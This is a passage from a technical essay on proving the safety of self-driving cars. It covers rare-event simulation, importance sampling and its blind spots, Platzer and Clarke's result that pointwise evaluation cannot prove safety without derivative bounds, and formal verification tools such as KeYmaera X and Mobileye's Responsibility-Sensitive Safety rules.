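They compared an older tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network. In two of their three scenarios, the neural network found a more likely collision than the tree search did, with less than 1% as many simulation steps. In one of these, it used a million steps instead of 1.6 billion. In the third scenario, it used 800,000 steps, 43% of the tree search's 1.85 million, although they claim a reduction as large as in the other two.

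That scenario was also the most useful for improving the car. The car ignored a pedestrian walking towards the crossing until the pedestrian was in the road, and its designers could fix this by having it watch the kerb. In the other two scenarios a pedestrian turned into the car's path, and Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian. They suggest limiting the search to collisions that are the car's fault, but this requires a formal definition of fault, which O'Kelly and colleagues think will always be partly subjective.

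A single failure of this kind disproves a universal claim about the simulated car. It reveals very little about the failure rate, which depends on the total probability of all the ways to fail. If the likeliest failure has a probability of 1 in a billion, the car might have no others, or it might have a thousand almost as likely, which would bring the total to nearly 1 in a million. The search would return the same result in both cases. If the search finds nothing, the car may be safe or the search may have been poor.

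### Changing only the moments that matter

Long drives are a problem for importance sampling. A simulated car encounters thousands of decisions by other drivers, and each one that the engineers make more or less likely multiplies the weight by another factor. Suppose each factor has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. After three altered decisions, the weight's standard deviation is about 17% of its average. After 1,000, it is about 145 times the average, and a handful of runs determine the estimate.

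In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) therefore left most of the traffic unchanged. They trained the surrounding cars to make a dangerous manoeuvre only at selected moments, which keeps the number of factors small, and corrected the estimate to account for those moments.

Learning which moments to choose is difficult because almost nothing in an ordinary drive affects safety. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, removed the uneventful moments from the training data, so the neural networks learned only from situations where a crash was a real possibility. In their poster, they report that tests became 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. They also drove a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving program,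 on highway and urban test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. Michigan Engineering (2023) emphasised that this lowers the cost of testing, since the car meets more rare events in less time.

A speed-up measured for one kind of crash in one simulator may not hold for other kinds of crash or other simulators. If a speed-up of 100,000 did hold for deaths, the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock required to measure the human death rate to within 20% would shrink to 88,000. Researchers can check an estimate of a fairly common crash against plain simulation, but at the human death rate this check would take about 74 billion runs of the length Norden and colleagues used.

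More recent work aims to improve the cars as well as test them. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2026 paper in *Nature Communications* on using dense learning to overcome "safety performance stagnation". *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as proof that a learning program can actively expose failures, but says that reinforcement learning in general still often suffers from sparse rewards, meaning the program rarely gets useful feedback. Exposing failures is valuable, but a company that wants to claim a low death rate also needs to know that the search hasn't missed a common type of failure.

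### When the search misses a way to fail

Suppose a car can fail in two unrelated ways. It may brake too late behind a lorry, with a probability of 1 in a billion per run, or fail to see a cyclist at dusk, with a probability of 9 in a billion. The true failure probability is 10 in a billion, but the search finds only the late braking.

The engineers alter the simulation so that the lorry causes a crash in one run out of 100 and leave the cyclists unchanged. In 10,000 runs they get about 100 lorry crashes, each with a weight of 1 in 10 million, and estimate a failure probability of 1 in a billion. All the weights are equal, so the reported standard error is only 10%. The estimate is ten times too low, but the engineers cannot tell this from the results.

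The method is still unbiased, meaning its estimates are correct on average over many repetitions. The chance that a cyclist crash occurs in the 10,000 runs is about 1 in 11,000. Such a crash would have a weight of 1 and raise the estimate to about 1 in 10,000, which is 10,000 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates. A company that runs the test once will almost certainly get an underestimate, so a claim that a method is unbiased should give it little reassurance.

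Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that this can happen even with a single random input. The input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails if the input is above an upper limit or below a lower one. The altered distribution has the same shape but is centred on the upper limit. If the limits are 6 and −5.63, the probability of failure is about 1 in a billion at the upper end and 9 in a billion at the lower end, as in the example. With 10,000 runs, the estimate will be close to 1 in a billion, with a reported error of about 3%. The altered distribution produces a value below −5.63 less than once in 10³⁰ runs, so more computing power would not reveal the mistake.

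They also found the problem in experiments. In one with two failure regions, a simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one. Its estimates were about 50% too low, while the reported error was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A version of the cross-entropy method that allowed for two regions worked well, but its users had to know that two would be enough. In another experiment, the system could fail in every direction, and even versions that allowed for 75 regions underestimated the probability of failure.

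O'Kelly and colleagues' highway results might contain the same error. The researchers estimated each driving program's failure probability at four safety thresholds, and in seven of the eight cases importance sampling gave a lower figure than their largest set of plain runs. The gap was widest for the camera program at 0.24 seconds, where importance sampling gave 190 in a million and the plain runs gave 432. The lower estimates could be due to chance, because estimates at neighbouring thresholds share the same runs, but a missed failure region would produce the same pattern.

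### An upper bound instead of an estimate

Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the failure probability, so that any errors make the car look worse than it is. They have to assume that if a car fails under some conditions, it also fails under all more extreme ones. Suppose a simulated car stays safe when the car ahead brakes at 4 metres per second per second and its own sensors react one second late. Under this assumption, that one run shows that the car is also safe for the infinitely many combinations of gentler braking and a shorter delay.

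The computer marks as safe everything the safe runs cover in this way and treats the rest as failure. The resulting region contains every real failure and usually some safe conditions. Its boundary is jagged, so a neural network replaces it with a smoother one, which the computer adjusts until the region again includes everything not known to be safe. Because the computer now has an exact description of the region, it can find the most likely point in every part of it by solving a series of optimisation problems. Importance sampling then draws runs around all of these points, so it can't miss any part of the region.

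They tried the method on a simulated car that spends 60 seconds following a human driver who changes speed at random every four seconds. They say that 1,000 runs, which took about 400 seconds, were enough to assess whether the crash probability was below 1 in 100 million. They estimate that plain simulation would take 3.7 months. However, the method gives a bound that may be too pessimistic. In an example without cars, the bound was up to 2.5 times the true probability.

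The guarantee depends on the assumption about extreme conditions, which is often false for driving. A pedestrian who runs across the road may get out of the car's way in time, while one who walks would be hit. The braking program with the faulty band of speeds also violates the assumption. If the car passed a test at 25 metres per second, the method would mark all lower speeds as safe, including those at which the program ignores obstacles.

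In the car-following example, Arief and colleagues support the assumption with plots of simulated runs that vary two of the 15 inputs at a time and hold the others fixed. This is reasonable evidence for a simple car-following rule, but it comes from testing, so the guarantee depends on a pattern seen in a sample. The guarantee also requires knowing the probability distribution of the inputs, and extreme values must become unlikely quickly enough. For real traffic, somebody has to estimate that distribution from data.

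### Does the simulator match the road?

Even a perfect calculation gives the failure probability only for the simulated traffic, roads and sensors. Norden and colleagues write that no search algorithm can correct for an unrealistic simulator, and that how to build and validate the traffic model is an open question.

Small mistakes in modeling rare events can have large effects. In the first example, hard braking and sensor failure each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the simulation treated them as independent. Suppose that both actually happen only in heavy rain, which affects one run in 100, and that each then has a probability of 1 in 100. Each event is still as common overall as in the simulation, but the two coincide in one run in a million instead of one in 100 million, so crashes are 100 times more likely than the simulation predicts.

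An engineer who checked the two frequencies separately would find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the engineer would need about 300 million recorded stretches of road without a coincidence to show that the two events coincide less than once in 100 million runs. At 200 metres each, those stretches add up to 37 million miles. Importance sampling saves computing time, but it does not reduce the real driving needed to check an assumption like this one.

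Researchers usually compare simulated traffic with recordings of ordinary driving. The model that O'Kelly and colleagues used had already matched recorded traffic fairly well on speeds, accelerations, lane changes and hard braking. These comparisons provide little evidence about how people behave in the second before a crash, because the recordings contain few crashes.

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* compares simulated crashes with real ones at a roundabout. The simulation produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality. The types and severity of the crashes also resembled those in police reports from 2016 to 2020. This is much better evidence than a match on ordinary driving, particularly if the researchers did not use the same crash records to adjust the model. But the crash rate at this roundabout is about 100 times the national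 rate of reported crashes that Kalra and Paddock used, and about 18,000 times the national death rate. This agreement does not show that the model accurately predicts deaths, or crashes on other roads.

The real crashes at the roundabout also cannot show how people would react to a self-driving car. They may cut in front of it because they expect it to brake, or hit it from behind when it stops for no obvious reason. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their traffic recordings contain no information about such interactions.

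Simulated tests can also leave out some of a car's sensors. CARLA had no model of radar when Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, although most cars that used OpenPilot had radar. The researchers accept that a real car might have avoided some of the simulated crashes. Tests on a track with virtual traffic, like those of Feng and colleagues, use the real car's brakes and steering. But if the driving software receives the virtual cars as data, the test doesn't show whether the cameras would have seen real ones.

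The most direct way to check a simulated failure rate is to compare it with the same car's record on the road. This is hard for OpenPilot. It had driven more than 10 million miles by 2019, so at the simulated rate of one failure per 1,250 miles it should have had about 8,000 failures. Norden and colleagues mention a lack of publicly discussed incidents. But a human driver supervises OpenPilot, and Comma AI reported in 2018 that the driver took over about once an hour, so most dangerous situations may have ended before anyone could count them as failures.

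Waymo is in a better position, because its cars have no driver to intervene. It could run its software in simulated traffic that matches its cities and see whether the simulator reproduces the 183 injury crashes in its first 271.3 million driverless miles. For a fair test, it would have to finalize the simulator's settings before looking at those crashes. A close match would be good evidence that the simulated injury rate is accurate, but the simulated death rate would remain almost unchecked, because Waymo's record contains only two deaths.

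## What did Platzer and Clarke prove about numerical evaluation?

Each simulated run starts from one exact state, so even a good search, which stops after finitely many runs, leaves the states in between untried. Platzer and Clarke asked whether such calculations can ever prove that a system is safe whichever permitted state it starts from. Their answer depends on whether the engineers also have a bound on the derivative. Hunt and colleagues cite the paper only for its negative result, but seven of its eight numbered propositions are positive.

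### The question and the theorem

Platzer and Clarke study the simplest piece of a hybrid system's behaviour, a single stretch of continuous motion without any switches. Their Problem 1 gives an algorithm four things:

- the flow φ, which has continuous derivatives, and whose value at any rational point a computer can calculate to any precision
- a closed and bounded domain D of states and times
- a set B of bad states
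- a tolerance ε, which may be zero

The algorithm has to decide whether

U_ε(Post_φ(Y)) ∩ B = ∅

Here Post_φ(Y) is the set of states the system can reach from the starting states Y within the domain D, and U_ε widens that set by ε in every direction. The condition holds if every reachable state is at least ε away from every bad state.

According to Proposition 6, this problem is not semidecidable for an algorithm that can only evaluate φ and its derivatives at individual points. In other words, no such algorithm can return "safe" for every safe system without also returning it for some unsafe one. This is true for any tolerance, however large, and for derivatives of any order, even if φ is always a polynomial in one variable with rational coefficients.

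The tolerance matters because near misses often make questions like this one undecidable. A computer that works with approximations cannot distinguish a car that stops exactly at a wall from one that stops a trillionth of a millimetre short of it. Engineers would reject both cars anyway, and a tolerance lets the algorithm do the same. The tolerance doesn't help with Proposition 6, because the failures in the proof can overshoot the limit by any amount.

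Confirming that a system is unsafe is easier. If some starting point leads closer to a bad state than the tolerance allows, nearby points do too, because the flow is continuous. An algorithm that tries every rational point in turn will eventually try one of them.

### The proof

Let D be the interval from 0 to 1, and count every value of 1 or more as a failure. Suppose an algorithm solves the problem.

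1. Run the algorithm on the function φ(x) = 0. This function never gets near 1, so the algorithm has to stop and return "safe".
2. List the points x₁, …, x_N at which it evaluated the function or one of its derivatives, and note the highest order of derivative, k. The list is finite because the algorithm stopped.
3. Pick a point c that is not on the list. Build a polynomial g that equals 2 at c but is zero at every point on the list, along with its first k derivatives.
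4. Run the algorithm on g. Every evaluation gives the same result as before, so the algorithm evaluates the same points and returns "safe" again. This time it is wrong.

Platzer and Clarke get g from Hermite interpolation, a standard method for building polynomials with chosen values and derivatives. In this case a formula gives it directly:

g(x) = 2 × ((x − x₁)/(c − x₁))^(k+1) × … × ((x − x_N)/(c − x_N))^(k+1)

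At c every fraction equals 1, so g(c) is 2. At each tested point one of the fractions is zero, so g is zero, and the power k + 1 makes its first k derivatives zero too. For a larger tolerance, the same construction works with a larger value of g(c).

Using each result to choose the next point doesn't help the algorithm, because the results for φ and g are identical and lead to the same choices. More computing power only makes the list of points longer. Platzer and Clarke point out that the proof covers every machine limited to finitely many evaluations in a bounded time, including theoretical machines that calculate with exact real numbers.

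Numerical analysts use the same kind of proof. *Qubit Complexity of Continuous Problems* calls it an adversary argument, because an imaginary adversary can always claim that the input was some other function with the same values at the tested points. In the paper's example, no number of evaluations can guarantee any given accuracy in calculating a function's integral if the function is known only to have one. Platzer and Clarke's Proposition 6 therefore applied a standard method to the verification of hybrid systems.

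### An example with three tests

Suppose the algorithm evaluates the function and its slope at 0, 0.5 and 1, gets zero every time, and returns "safe". These results are correct for φ(x) = 0, but they are also correct for

g(x) = (8192/9) x² (x − 0.5)² (x − 1)²

The three squared factors make g and its slope zero at all three tests. At x = 0.25 the factors are 1/16, 1/16 and 9/16, so g(0.25) is 2, twice the failure limit.

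This function fails between about 0.088 and 0.355 and again between 0.645 and 0.912, which is 53% of the interval. One test at a random point would probably find a failure, and ten would find one more than 99.9% of the time. The three fixed tests miss the failures only because g was constructed to pass them.

Hunt and colleagues cite the theorem to support a guarantee that covers even measure-zero events, but the proof does not involve such events. A continuous function that reaches 2 at one point is also above 1 in a range around that point, so every function constructed in the proof fails on a range of nonzero width.

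That range can be very narrow. Multiplying g by (1 − (x − 0.25)²)^N leaves the three test results and the value g(0.25) = 2 unchanged, but shrinks the function everywhere else. If N is a million, only about 1/600 of the interval is unsafe, and it takes about 1,800 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding the failure. Increasing N can make the unsafe range arbitrarily narrow, so no fixed number of random tests is enough to find every such failure reliably.

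Engineers can still use random tests and the rule of three to support a claim about the failure rate, even if they know nothing about how the function behaves between the tests.

The polynomial g has degree 6, meaning that its highest power of x is x⁶. If the engineers knew that the degree was at most 5, the three tests would prove safety. The tests give three values and three slopes, and these six facts determine a polynomial of degree at most 5. Since all six are zero, the polynomial would have to be the zero function. In general, d + 1 values determine a polynomial of degree at most d, so the theorem depends on the degree having no known limit.

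An algorithm that has the formula for g doesn't need the tests. It can set the slope to zero and solve to find that g peaks at about 2.11. Platzer and Clarke prove that an algorithm with the formula of a polynomial flow can always decide whether the flow reaches a bad state, provided that polynomial equations and inequalities also describe the domain, the starting states and the bad states. So a symbolic algorithm can handle the polynomials on which every numerical algorithm fails in Proposition 6.

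### When finitely many evaluations are enough

Every polynomial has a greatest slope on the interval from 0 to 1. For g it is about 15.7. The algorithm in the proof goes wrong because it has no information about how large that slope is.

Suppose the engineers know that the slope is never steeper than 3 in either direction. Every point between 0 and 1 is within 0.25 of a test, so a function that is zero at all three tests can rise to at most 0.75 between them. It cannot reach 1, so the three tests are enough to prove that it is safe.

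Proposition 5 turns this into a general method. If b is the greatest slope and x is within a distance δ of a tested point xᵢ, then

|φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)| ≤ bδ

This follows from the mean value theorem, by which the average slope between two points equals the actual slope somewhere between them. If the computer's rounding error at each test is at most r, the total uncertainty about any untested value is bδ + r. Engineers who know b can make this smaller than any positive tolerance by using a finer grid and more precise arithmetic.

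If the slope is at most 10 and the tolerance is 0.5, then 13 evenly spaced tests, including one at each end, cover the whole interval. The tests are 1/12 apart, so no point is more than 1/24 from a test, and the value can change by at most 0.42 over that distance. The remaining 0.08 allows for rounding errors. If all 13 results are below 0.5, no value anywhere in the interval reaches 1.

If one of the results is 0.5 or more, the system may still be safe, so Platzer and Clarke's procedure halves the grid spacing and tries again. It repeats this until it has proved the system safe, or until the uncertainty is so small that engineers should reject the system anyway for coming too close to failure. Platzer and Clarke call such a system fragile.

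The remaining difficulty is finding b. In *Numerical versus Symbolic Analysis*, slides for a course at Carnegie Mellon University, Platzer states the proposition and then asks whether finding bounds is any easier than verification. Testing more points cannot establish the bound, because a finite number of slope measurements can miss a steep section, just as a finite number of values can miss a peak. In the example, the slope of g is zero at all three test points.

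For simple physical motion, the bound can be worked out from the equations without running a test. A car that brakes from speed v at 5 metres per second per second has travelled vt − 2.5t² metres after t seconds. An extra metre per second of starting speed adds t metres, which is at most 4 metres if the car starts at no more than 20 metres per second, because it stops within 4 seconds. An extra second adds at most 20 metres.

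Software is harder to bound. The braking program with the faulty band of speeds stops the car from 19.99 metres per second but lets it crash from 20.00001. The outcome jumps at the edge of the band, so no finite bound on its rate of change is correct there. Engineers who assumed a bound because cars move smoothly could approve the program after a careful grid of tests. A hybrid model would represent the band's two edges as switches and treat the motion on each side separately, but someone would have to read the program to find those edges.

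Simulators usually don't have a formula for the flow either. They have a differential equation, which gives the rate of change in each state, and they calculate the motion in small time steps. Proposition 8 covers this case. It requires a known Lipschitz constant ℓ, which limits how much the rate of change can differ between two nearby states. Two motions that start a distance d apart are then at most

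d × e^(ℓt)

apart after t seconds. Platzer and Clarke add the error from the gaps between recorded times and the error of the numerical method, and show how to choose a finite grid that keeps the total below the tolerance.

The exponential can require an extremely fine grid. If ℓ is 1 per second, differences can grow 22,000-fold in ten seconds, so the starting states have to be 22,000 times closer together than the tolerance. Differences do grow that fast in some systems, but in others the formula greatly overestimates the growth. For a car that brakes for four seconds, with ℓ = 1, the formula allows differences to grow 55-fold, while the exact equations give a factor of about 4.2.

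### More than one dimension

The state of a car on a straight road consists of two numbers, its position and its speed. The state of three cars in a lane consists of six. A grid with 13 values for each of the six numbers has 13⁶ points, or about 4.8 million.

| Cars in the lane | Numbers in the state | Tests on the grid | Time at a million tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 169 | under a millisecond |
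| 3 | 6 | 4.8 million | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 12 | 23 trillion | 9 months |
| 10 | 20 | 1.9 × 10²² | 600 million years |

These counts assume that the result changes by at most 10 times the largest change in any single number. Platzer and Clarke instead use ordinary straight-line distance, which puts the middle of a six-dimensional grid cell √6 times half the grid spacing away from each corner. The engineers then need 26 points for each number, or about 309 million tests for three cars.

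A cautious bound also requires many more tests when there are many dimensions. Doubling the estimate of b roughly doubles the number of tests in one dimension but multiplies it by 64 in six.

Placing the tests more cleverly can't help much in the worst case. The mathematician Yurii Nesterov proves this for the closely related task of finding a function's lowest value to within a tolerance ε. He imagines a "resisting oracle" that returns zero at every test and constructs the worst function only after the method has stopped. If L is the known limit on the slope and n is the number of dimensions, any method that only evaluates the function needs at least (L/2ε)ⁿ evaluations, which is a million in the six-dimensional example. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge describe a grid search that never needs more than 12⁶, or about 3 million, so the best possible method saves at most two thirds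 of that grid's evaluations.

Calculating a function's average runs into the same difficulty as finding its extreme value. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (2013) builds hard functions from the distance to the nearest tested point, which is zero at every test and has a slope of at most 1. For small enough errors, the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the dimension d, even if the maximum slope shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) calls such a function a fooling function, because a method that gets only zeros from its tests must give the same answer for the function and its negative.

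However, these lower bounds apply to deterministic algorithms. *A gentle introduction to approximating high-dimensional integrals with lattice rules* (2026) allows such algorithms to choose each point based on earlier results, and sometimes to use derivatives, but not to choose points at random. Random sampling avoids the problem for averages. When it is used to estimate a failure rate, the error depends only on the rate and the number of samples, not on how many numbers describe the state.

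Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles depends only on the human death rate, so it would be the same if traffic were ten times as complicated. But the number of grid tests needed for a universal claim grows by a factor of about 10²⁰ when going from one car to ten. Grid testing can therefore prove the safety of a small component with a few inputs, such as a rule for following one other car, but not the safety of a whole car in traffic.

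### A probability in place of a bound

Proposition 7 covers the case where engineers can't find a definite limit on the slope but still think very steep slopes are unlikely. It assumes a probability distribution over flows in which the probability of a slope above b tends to zero as b increases. The probability of a wrong answer then tends to zero as the grid becomes finer.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose no tested value comes within ε of failure, but the system fails at some untested point. The nearest test is at most a distance ν away, where ν is the largest gap between any point and its nearest test. The value changes by at least ε over that distance, so the slope must be at least ε/ν somewhere. The probability of wrongly returning "safe" is therefore at most

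P(slope ≥ ε/ν)

As ν shrinks, ε/ν grows and this probability falls to zero.

Platzer and Clarke call their assumptions fairly mild, and this one is even milder than they suggest. A function with a continuous derivative on a closed and bounded domain has a finite maximum slope. As b increases, fewer and fewer functions are steeper than b, and no function is steeper than every b. Any probability distribution whose total is 1 therefore satisfies the assumption.

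But engineers can't work out how many tests to run from an assumption that always holds. They need to know the tail of the distribution, which is how quickly the probability of steep slopes falls as the slopes get steeper. The table shows how many tests in one dimension keep the probability of wrongly concluding "safe" below 1 in 100 million, with a tolerance of 0.5.

| Assumed P(slope above b), for large b | Tests needed |
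|---|---|
| e^(−b) | 19 |
| 1/b² | 10,000 |
| 1/b | 100 million |
| 1/ln b | a number with more than 43 million digits |

All four distributions satisfy the assumption of Proposition 7. In six dimensions, the third row becomes 10⁴⁸ tests.

Someone therefore has to justify the assumed probability of large derivatives, and experience can hardly do so. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1 in 100 million comparable systems have a derivative above some limit would take about 300 million such systems without an exception. As with Littlewood and Strigini's observers, most of the confidence has to come from what people believed before the test. Platzer and Clarke suggest that a system's design can make large derivatives unlikely. That is reasonable for a well-understood mechanism, but engineers who understand it that well can often work out a definite bound instead.

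A 1 in 100 million chance of a wrong answer refers to a random draw from possible systems, so it doesn't mean that an approved car fails once in 100 million miles. If the answer is wrong, the car could fail in half of its permitted states.

### What the theorem does not cover

A road test differs from a numerical evaluation because the driver can't set the car's state exactly, the sensors measure it with errors, and the car passes through a continuous range of states rather than separate ones. The proof also allows flows that no car could follow, since tyres and engines limit how quickly a car's motion can change.

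Dijkstra's remark already shows that road tests can't prove a universal claim. Platzer and Clarke's result goes further for calculations on a model, because it shows that derivatives, generous tolerances and very simple functions don't help when nobody knows a bound.

An engineer who can read the braking program's source code can also see the condition that switches off the brakes, and doesn't have to hit the band of bad speeds by luck. But Pieter Collins (2011) notes in *Semantics and Computability of the Evolution of Hybrid Systems* that reachability in hybrid systems is undecidable in general, even with a complete description of the system. The exceptions include timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks. The undecidability result concerns systems that keep alternating between motion and switches, while Proposition 6 applies to a single stretch of motion.

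The theorem doesn't apply to systems with finitely many states either. Platzer points out in his slides that searching all the states of such a system always gives the right answer, though slowly. If there are infinitely many states and an algorithm can list them one by one, the search will find any reachable bad state but may run forever if there is none.

Every digital computer has finitely many states, but trying them all soon becomes impractical, for example with a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers. The rest of the car moves continuously, so even a complete test of its software would not prove that the car's motion is safe.

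### Evaluating a whole range at once

Instead of evaluating a function only at single points, a computer can calculate bounds on its values over a whole range of inputs. For every x between 0.24 and 0.26, x² lies between 0.0576 and 0.0676, and so does (x − 0.5)², while (x − 1)² lies between 0.5476 and 0.5776. Multiplying the lower bounds together, and then the upper ones, shows that g stays between 1.65 and 2.41 throughout that range. This proves in one calculation that all of the infinitely many points in the range are unsafe. The same method can prove that the zero function is safe at every point, with one calculation over the whole interval.

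Collins develops a theory of hybrid systems from information of this kind. He describes a function by listing pairs of boxes, where the function sends every point in the first box of a pair into the second. From this list, an algorithm can calculate, to any accuracy, the set of values that a continuous function takes on a closed and bounded domain. It can then confirm that a system is safe by dividing the domain into smaller and smaller boxes until none of the calculated ranges touches the bad states.

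Collins also shows that the list of boxes contains exactly the information needed to evaluate the function. This is consistent with Proposition 6 because the two results use different meanings of evaluation. In Collins's theory, a program receives x as a series of better and better approximations and must produce its answer in the same way. If it gives a value to within 0.1 after reading only the digits 0.25, that answer must be correct for every x that begins with those digits. Platzer and Clarke's algorithm receives the value at one exact point, which puts no limit on the values at neighbouring points.

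Even boxes have limits when a system can switch between modes. In one of Collins's examples, a point's position after t seconds is −(t − 1)², so it rises to 0 after one second and then falls back. The system switches to another mode if the position reaches a threshold a. The switch happens if a is slightly below 0 but not if it is slightly above. When a is exactly 0 but the computer has only approximations of it, no finite calculation can determine whether the switch happens, and the system reaches completely different states depending on whether it does.

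Collins proves that, because of such cases, no algorithm can calculate the reachable states of every hybrid system to arbitrary accuracy, even over a finite time. Redefining only what happens at the threshold doesn't help. But if there is a limit on how many switches can occur in a finite time, an algorithm can calculate a set that is certain to contain all the reachable states, and can keep tightening it. Wherever the algorithm can't determine whether a switch happens, it has to keep both possibilities.

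That is enough to confirm safety over a finite time for every system that would stay safe whether or not each doubtful switch occurred. A system that is safe only because it narrowly misses a threshold may never pass this check. An engineer would probably want to redesign it anyway, because a small error in the model could mean that the real system crosses the threshold.

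## Does formal proof give the guarantee that testing cannot?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property, usually with a computer checking every step. It can show that the property holds for every behavior the model allows, which no finite number of tests can do without further knowledge. Whether the property also holds for a real car depends on how well the model describes the car and its surroundings, which engineers have to find out by measuring.

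### One proof for every speed and distance

Fulton and Platzer state their rule for a car approaching an obstacle in general terms. At least once every T seconds, the software chooses either to accelerate at rate A or to brake at rate B. A disturbance can weaken the braking or strengthen the acceleration by up to d, so the weakest possible braking is b = B − d.

The proof uses a condition called an invariant, which stays true however long the car drives:

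distance to the obstacle > v²/(2b)

While this condition holds, the distance is above zero, so the car has not hit the obstacle. The proof only needs to show that the condition is true at the start and that neither choice can make it false.

1. If the car brakes from speed v to a lower speed w, it covers at most (v² − w²)/(2b) metres in doing so. It had more than v²/(2b) metres available, so it has more than w²/(2b) left, and the condition holds at the new speed.
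2. If the car accelerates, the software has already allowed for the distance covered and the speed gained before its next decision, so the condition still holds then.

The condition still holds after the first decision, so it also holds after the second and every later one. The letters stand for any permitted numbers, so these few lines cover infinitely many speeds, distances and sequences of decisions.

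A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second per second and a disturbance of up to 1, needs up to 28.6 metres to stop. If it can accelerate at 2 and its controller chooses between accelerating and braking once a second, it may accelerate only when the obstacle is more than 59.3 metres away.

An attempt to prove the faulty braking program safe would fail at the first step. Between 20 and 20.00002 metres per second the program doesn't brake, so the distance shrinks while the speed stays the same, and the condition eventually becomes false. Random tests would almost always miss this fault, but a proof attempt will always expose it, provided the proof is about the program the car actually runs. In their 2019 experiments, Fulton and Platzer translated their safety checks into Python by hand, although a verified method of translating such models into machine code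 existed. The proof would not have covered a mistake in the hand translation.

No algorithm can find a proof for every safe program, so engineers supply the difficult ideas, such as the invariant, and a tool called KeYmaera X checks the proof.

Now suppose ice cuts the braking rate from 8 to 3, with the same disturbance of up to 1. The car could then need 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it starts braking 30 metres from the obstacle, as the proof allows, it could hit the obstacle at almost 17 metres per second. The proof is still correct, but it assumes a braking rate of 8, which the car no longer has.

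### Noticing that the model no longer fits

KeYmaera X includes a tool called ModelPlex, which turns a proved model into checks for the car to run while driving. A controller monitor checks that the proof permits the chosen action. A model monitor then checks that the car's measured position and speed fit the equations. ModelPlex proves that these checks are correct, so the guarantee applies to the current drive as long as both checks pass and the measurements are right.

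If the disturbance can strengthen the braking as much as it can weaken it, a car that brakes from 20 metres per second on a dry road should be travelling at between 15.5 and 16.5 metres per second after half a second. On the ice it is still travelling at 18.5, and the model monitor raises an alarm. But if the obstacle was 30 metres away when the braking began, only about 20 metres remain, and the car needs at least 57 to stop. The alarm is correct but too late for the car to stop before the obstacle, though it would have been useful if the car had braked briefly a kilometre earlier.

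Fulton and Platzer built these monitors into reinforcement learning. While the model fits, the learning program may choose only actions that the proof permits. Once the model fails, the program may choose any action, because the list of permitted actions came from a model now known to be wrong. A refined version rewards the program for making the measurements agree with the model again, which in experiments quickly brought it back to states the proof covered. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that the safety guarantee is lost in the meantime unless there is a known limit on how far reality departs from the model.

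Fulton and Platzer's 2019 method starts with several candidate models and permits only actions that are safe under all of them. When measurements contradict a model, the program discards it. A car with one model for dry road and another for ice would keep 100 metres clear at 20 metres per second until its own braking ruled out the ice. Fulton and Platzer prove that the program never reaches an unsafe state if one of the candidates is accurate. In simulations of one car following another, with an unknown error in the following car's acceleration, the program had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while their earlier method had 204.

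However, the error stayed constant within each episode. A car that discarded the ice model on a dry road would have no accurate model left when it reached a frozen bridge.

### Aircraft that meet at right angles

Platzer and Clarke tried their methods on a manoeuvre for two aircraft on a collision course. When the aircraft come within a set distance of each other, both turn by the same fixed angle, fly half a circle as if around a roundabout, and then turn back to their original headings. The manoeuvre is supposed to keep them at least 5 miles apart.

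Two earlier groups had verified versions of the manoeuvre for aircraft whose paths cross at right angles. Platzer and Clarke also let the aircraft approach from other directions. For a reasonable range of settings, their program always found a case in which the manoeuvre fails, and it found the first after refining its grid only three times. The aircraft came within about 0.0016 miles (roughly 8 feet) of each other.

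The earlier proofs could be correct and still not cover these flights. A proof for aircraft meeting at right angles covers infinitely many states, but if headings vary continuously, the probability that an encounter the manoeuvre has to handle is at exactly 90 degrees is zero.

Only a search for counterexamples showed how much the assumption mattered. Platzer and Clarke proposed a new version of the maneuver in which the angle of each turn depends on where the aircraft are, so that both join the circle smoothly. They left the effect of errors in the aircraft's recorded positions for later work.

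### Formal rules for driving among other cars

A fixed obstacle is easier to deal with than another driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which formalizes five common-sense rules mathematically. A car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where it can't see well, and it must avoid any accident it can without causing another.

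For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate a safe following distance from a worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating for a response time ρ and then brakes, perhaps no harder than its guaranteed minimum. If the rear and front cars start at speeds v_r and v_f, the safe distance is

v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b_min its weakest braking and b_max the front car's hardest braking.

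Two cars are travelling one behind the other at 25 metres per second, about 56 miles per hour, and the rear car takes half a second to respond when the front car brakes. If the rear car can accelerate at up to 0.3g and brake at 0.6g or more, where g is 9.8 metres per second per second, it covers up to 12.9 metres before braking and up to 59.5 metres while braking. If the front car brakes at 1g at most, it covers at least 31.9 metres. The safe distance is the rear car's total minus the front car's, or 40.5 metres.

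The proof again works step by step. A collision can happen only after the distance has become unsafe, and from that moment the rear car must follow the prescribed response until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. No collision can occur during that response, so none can occur. The car can work out an acceleration limit for each neighbouring car separately and obey the strictest, which keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic.

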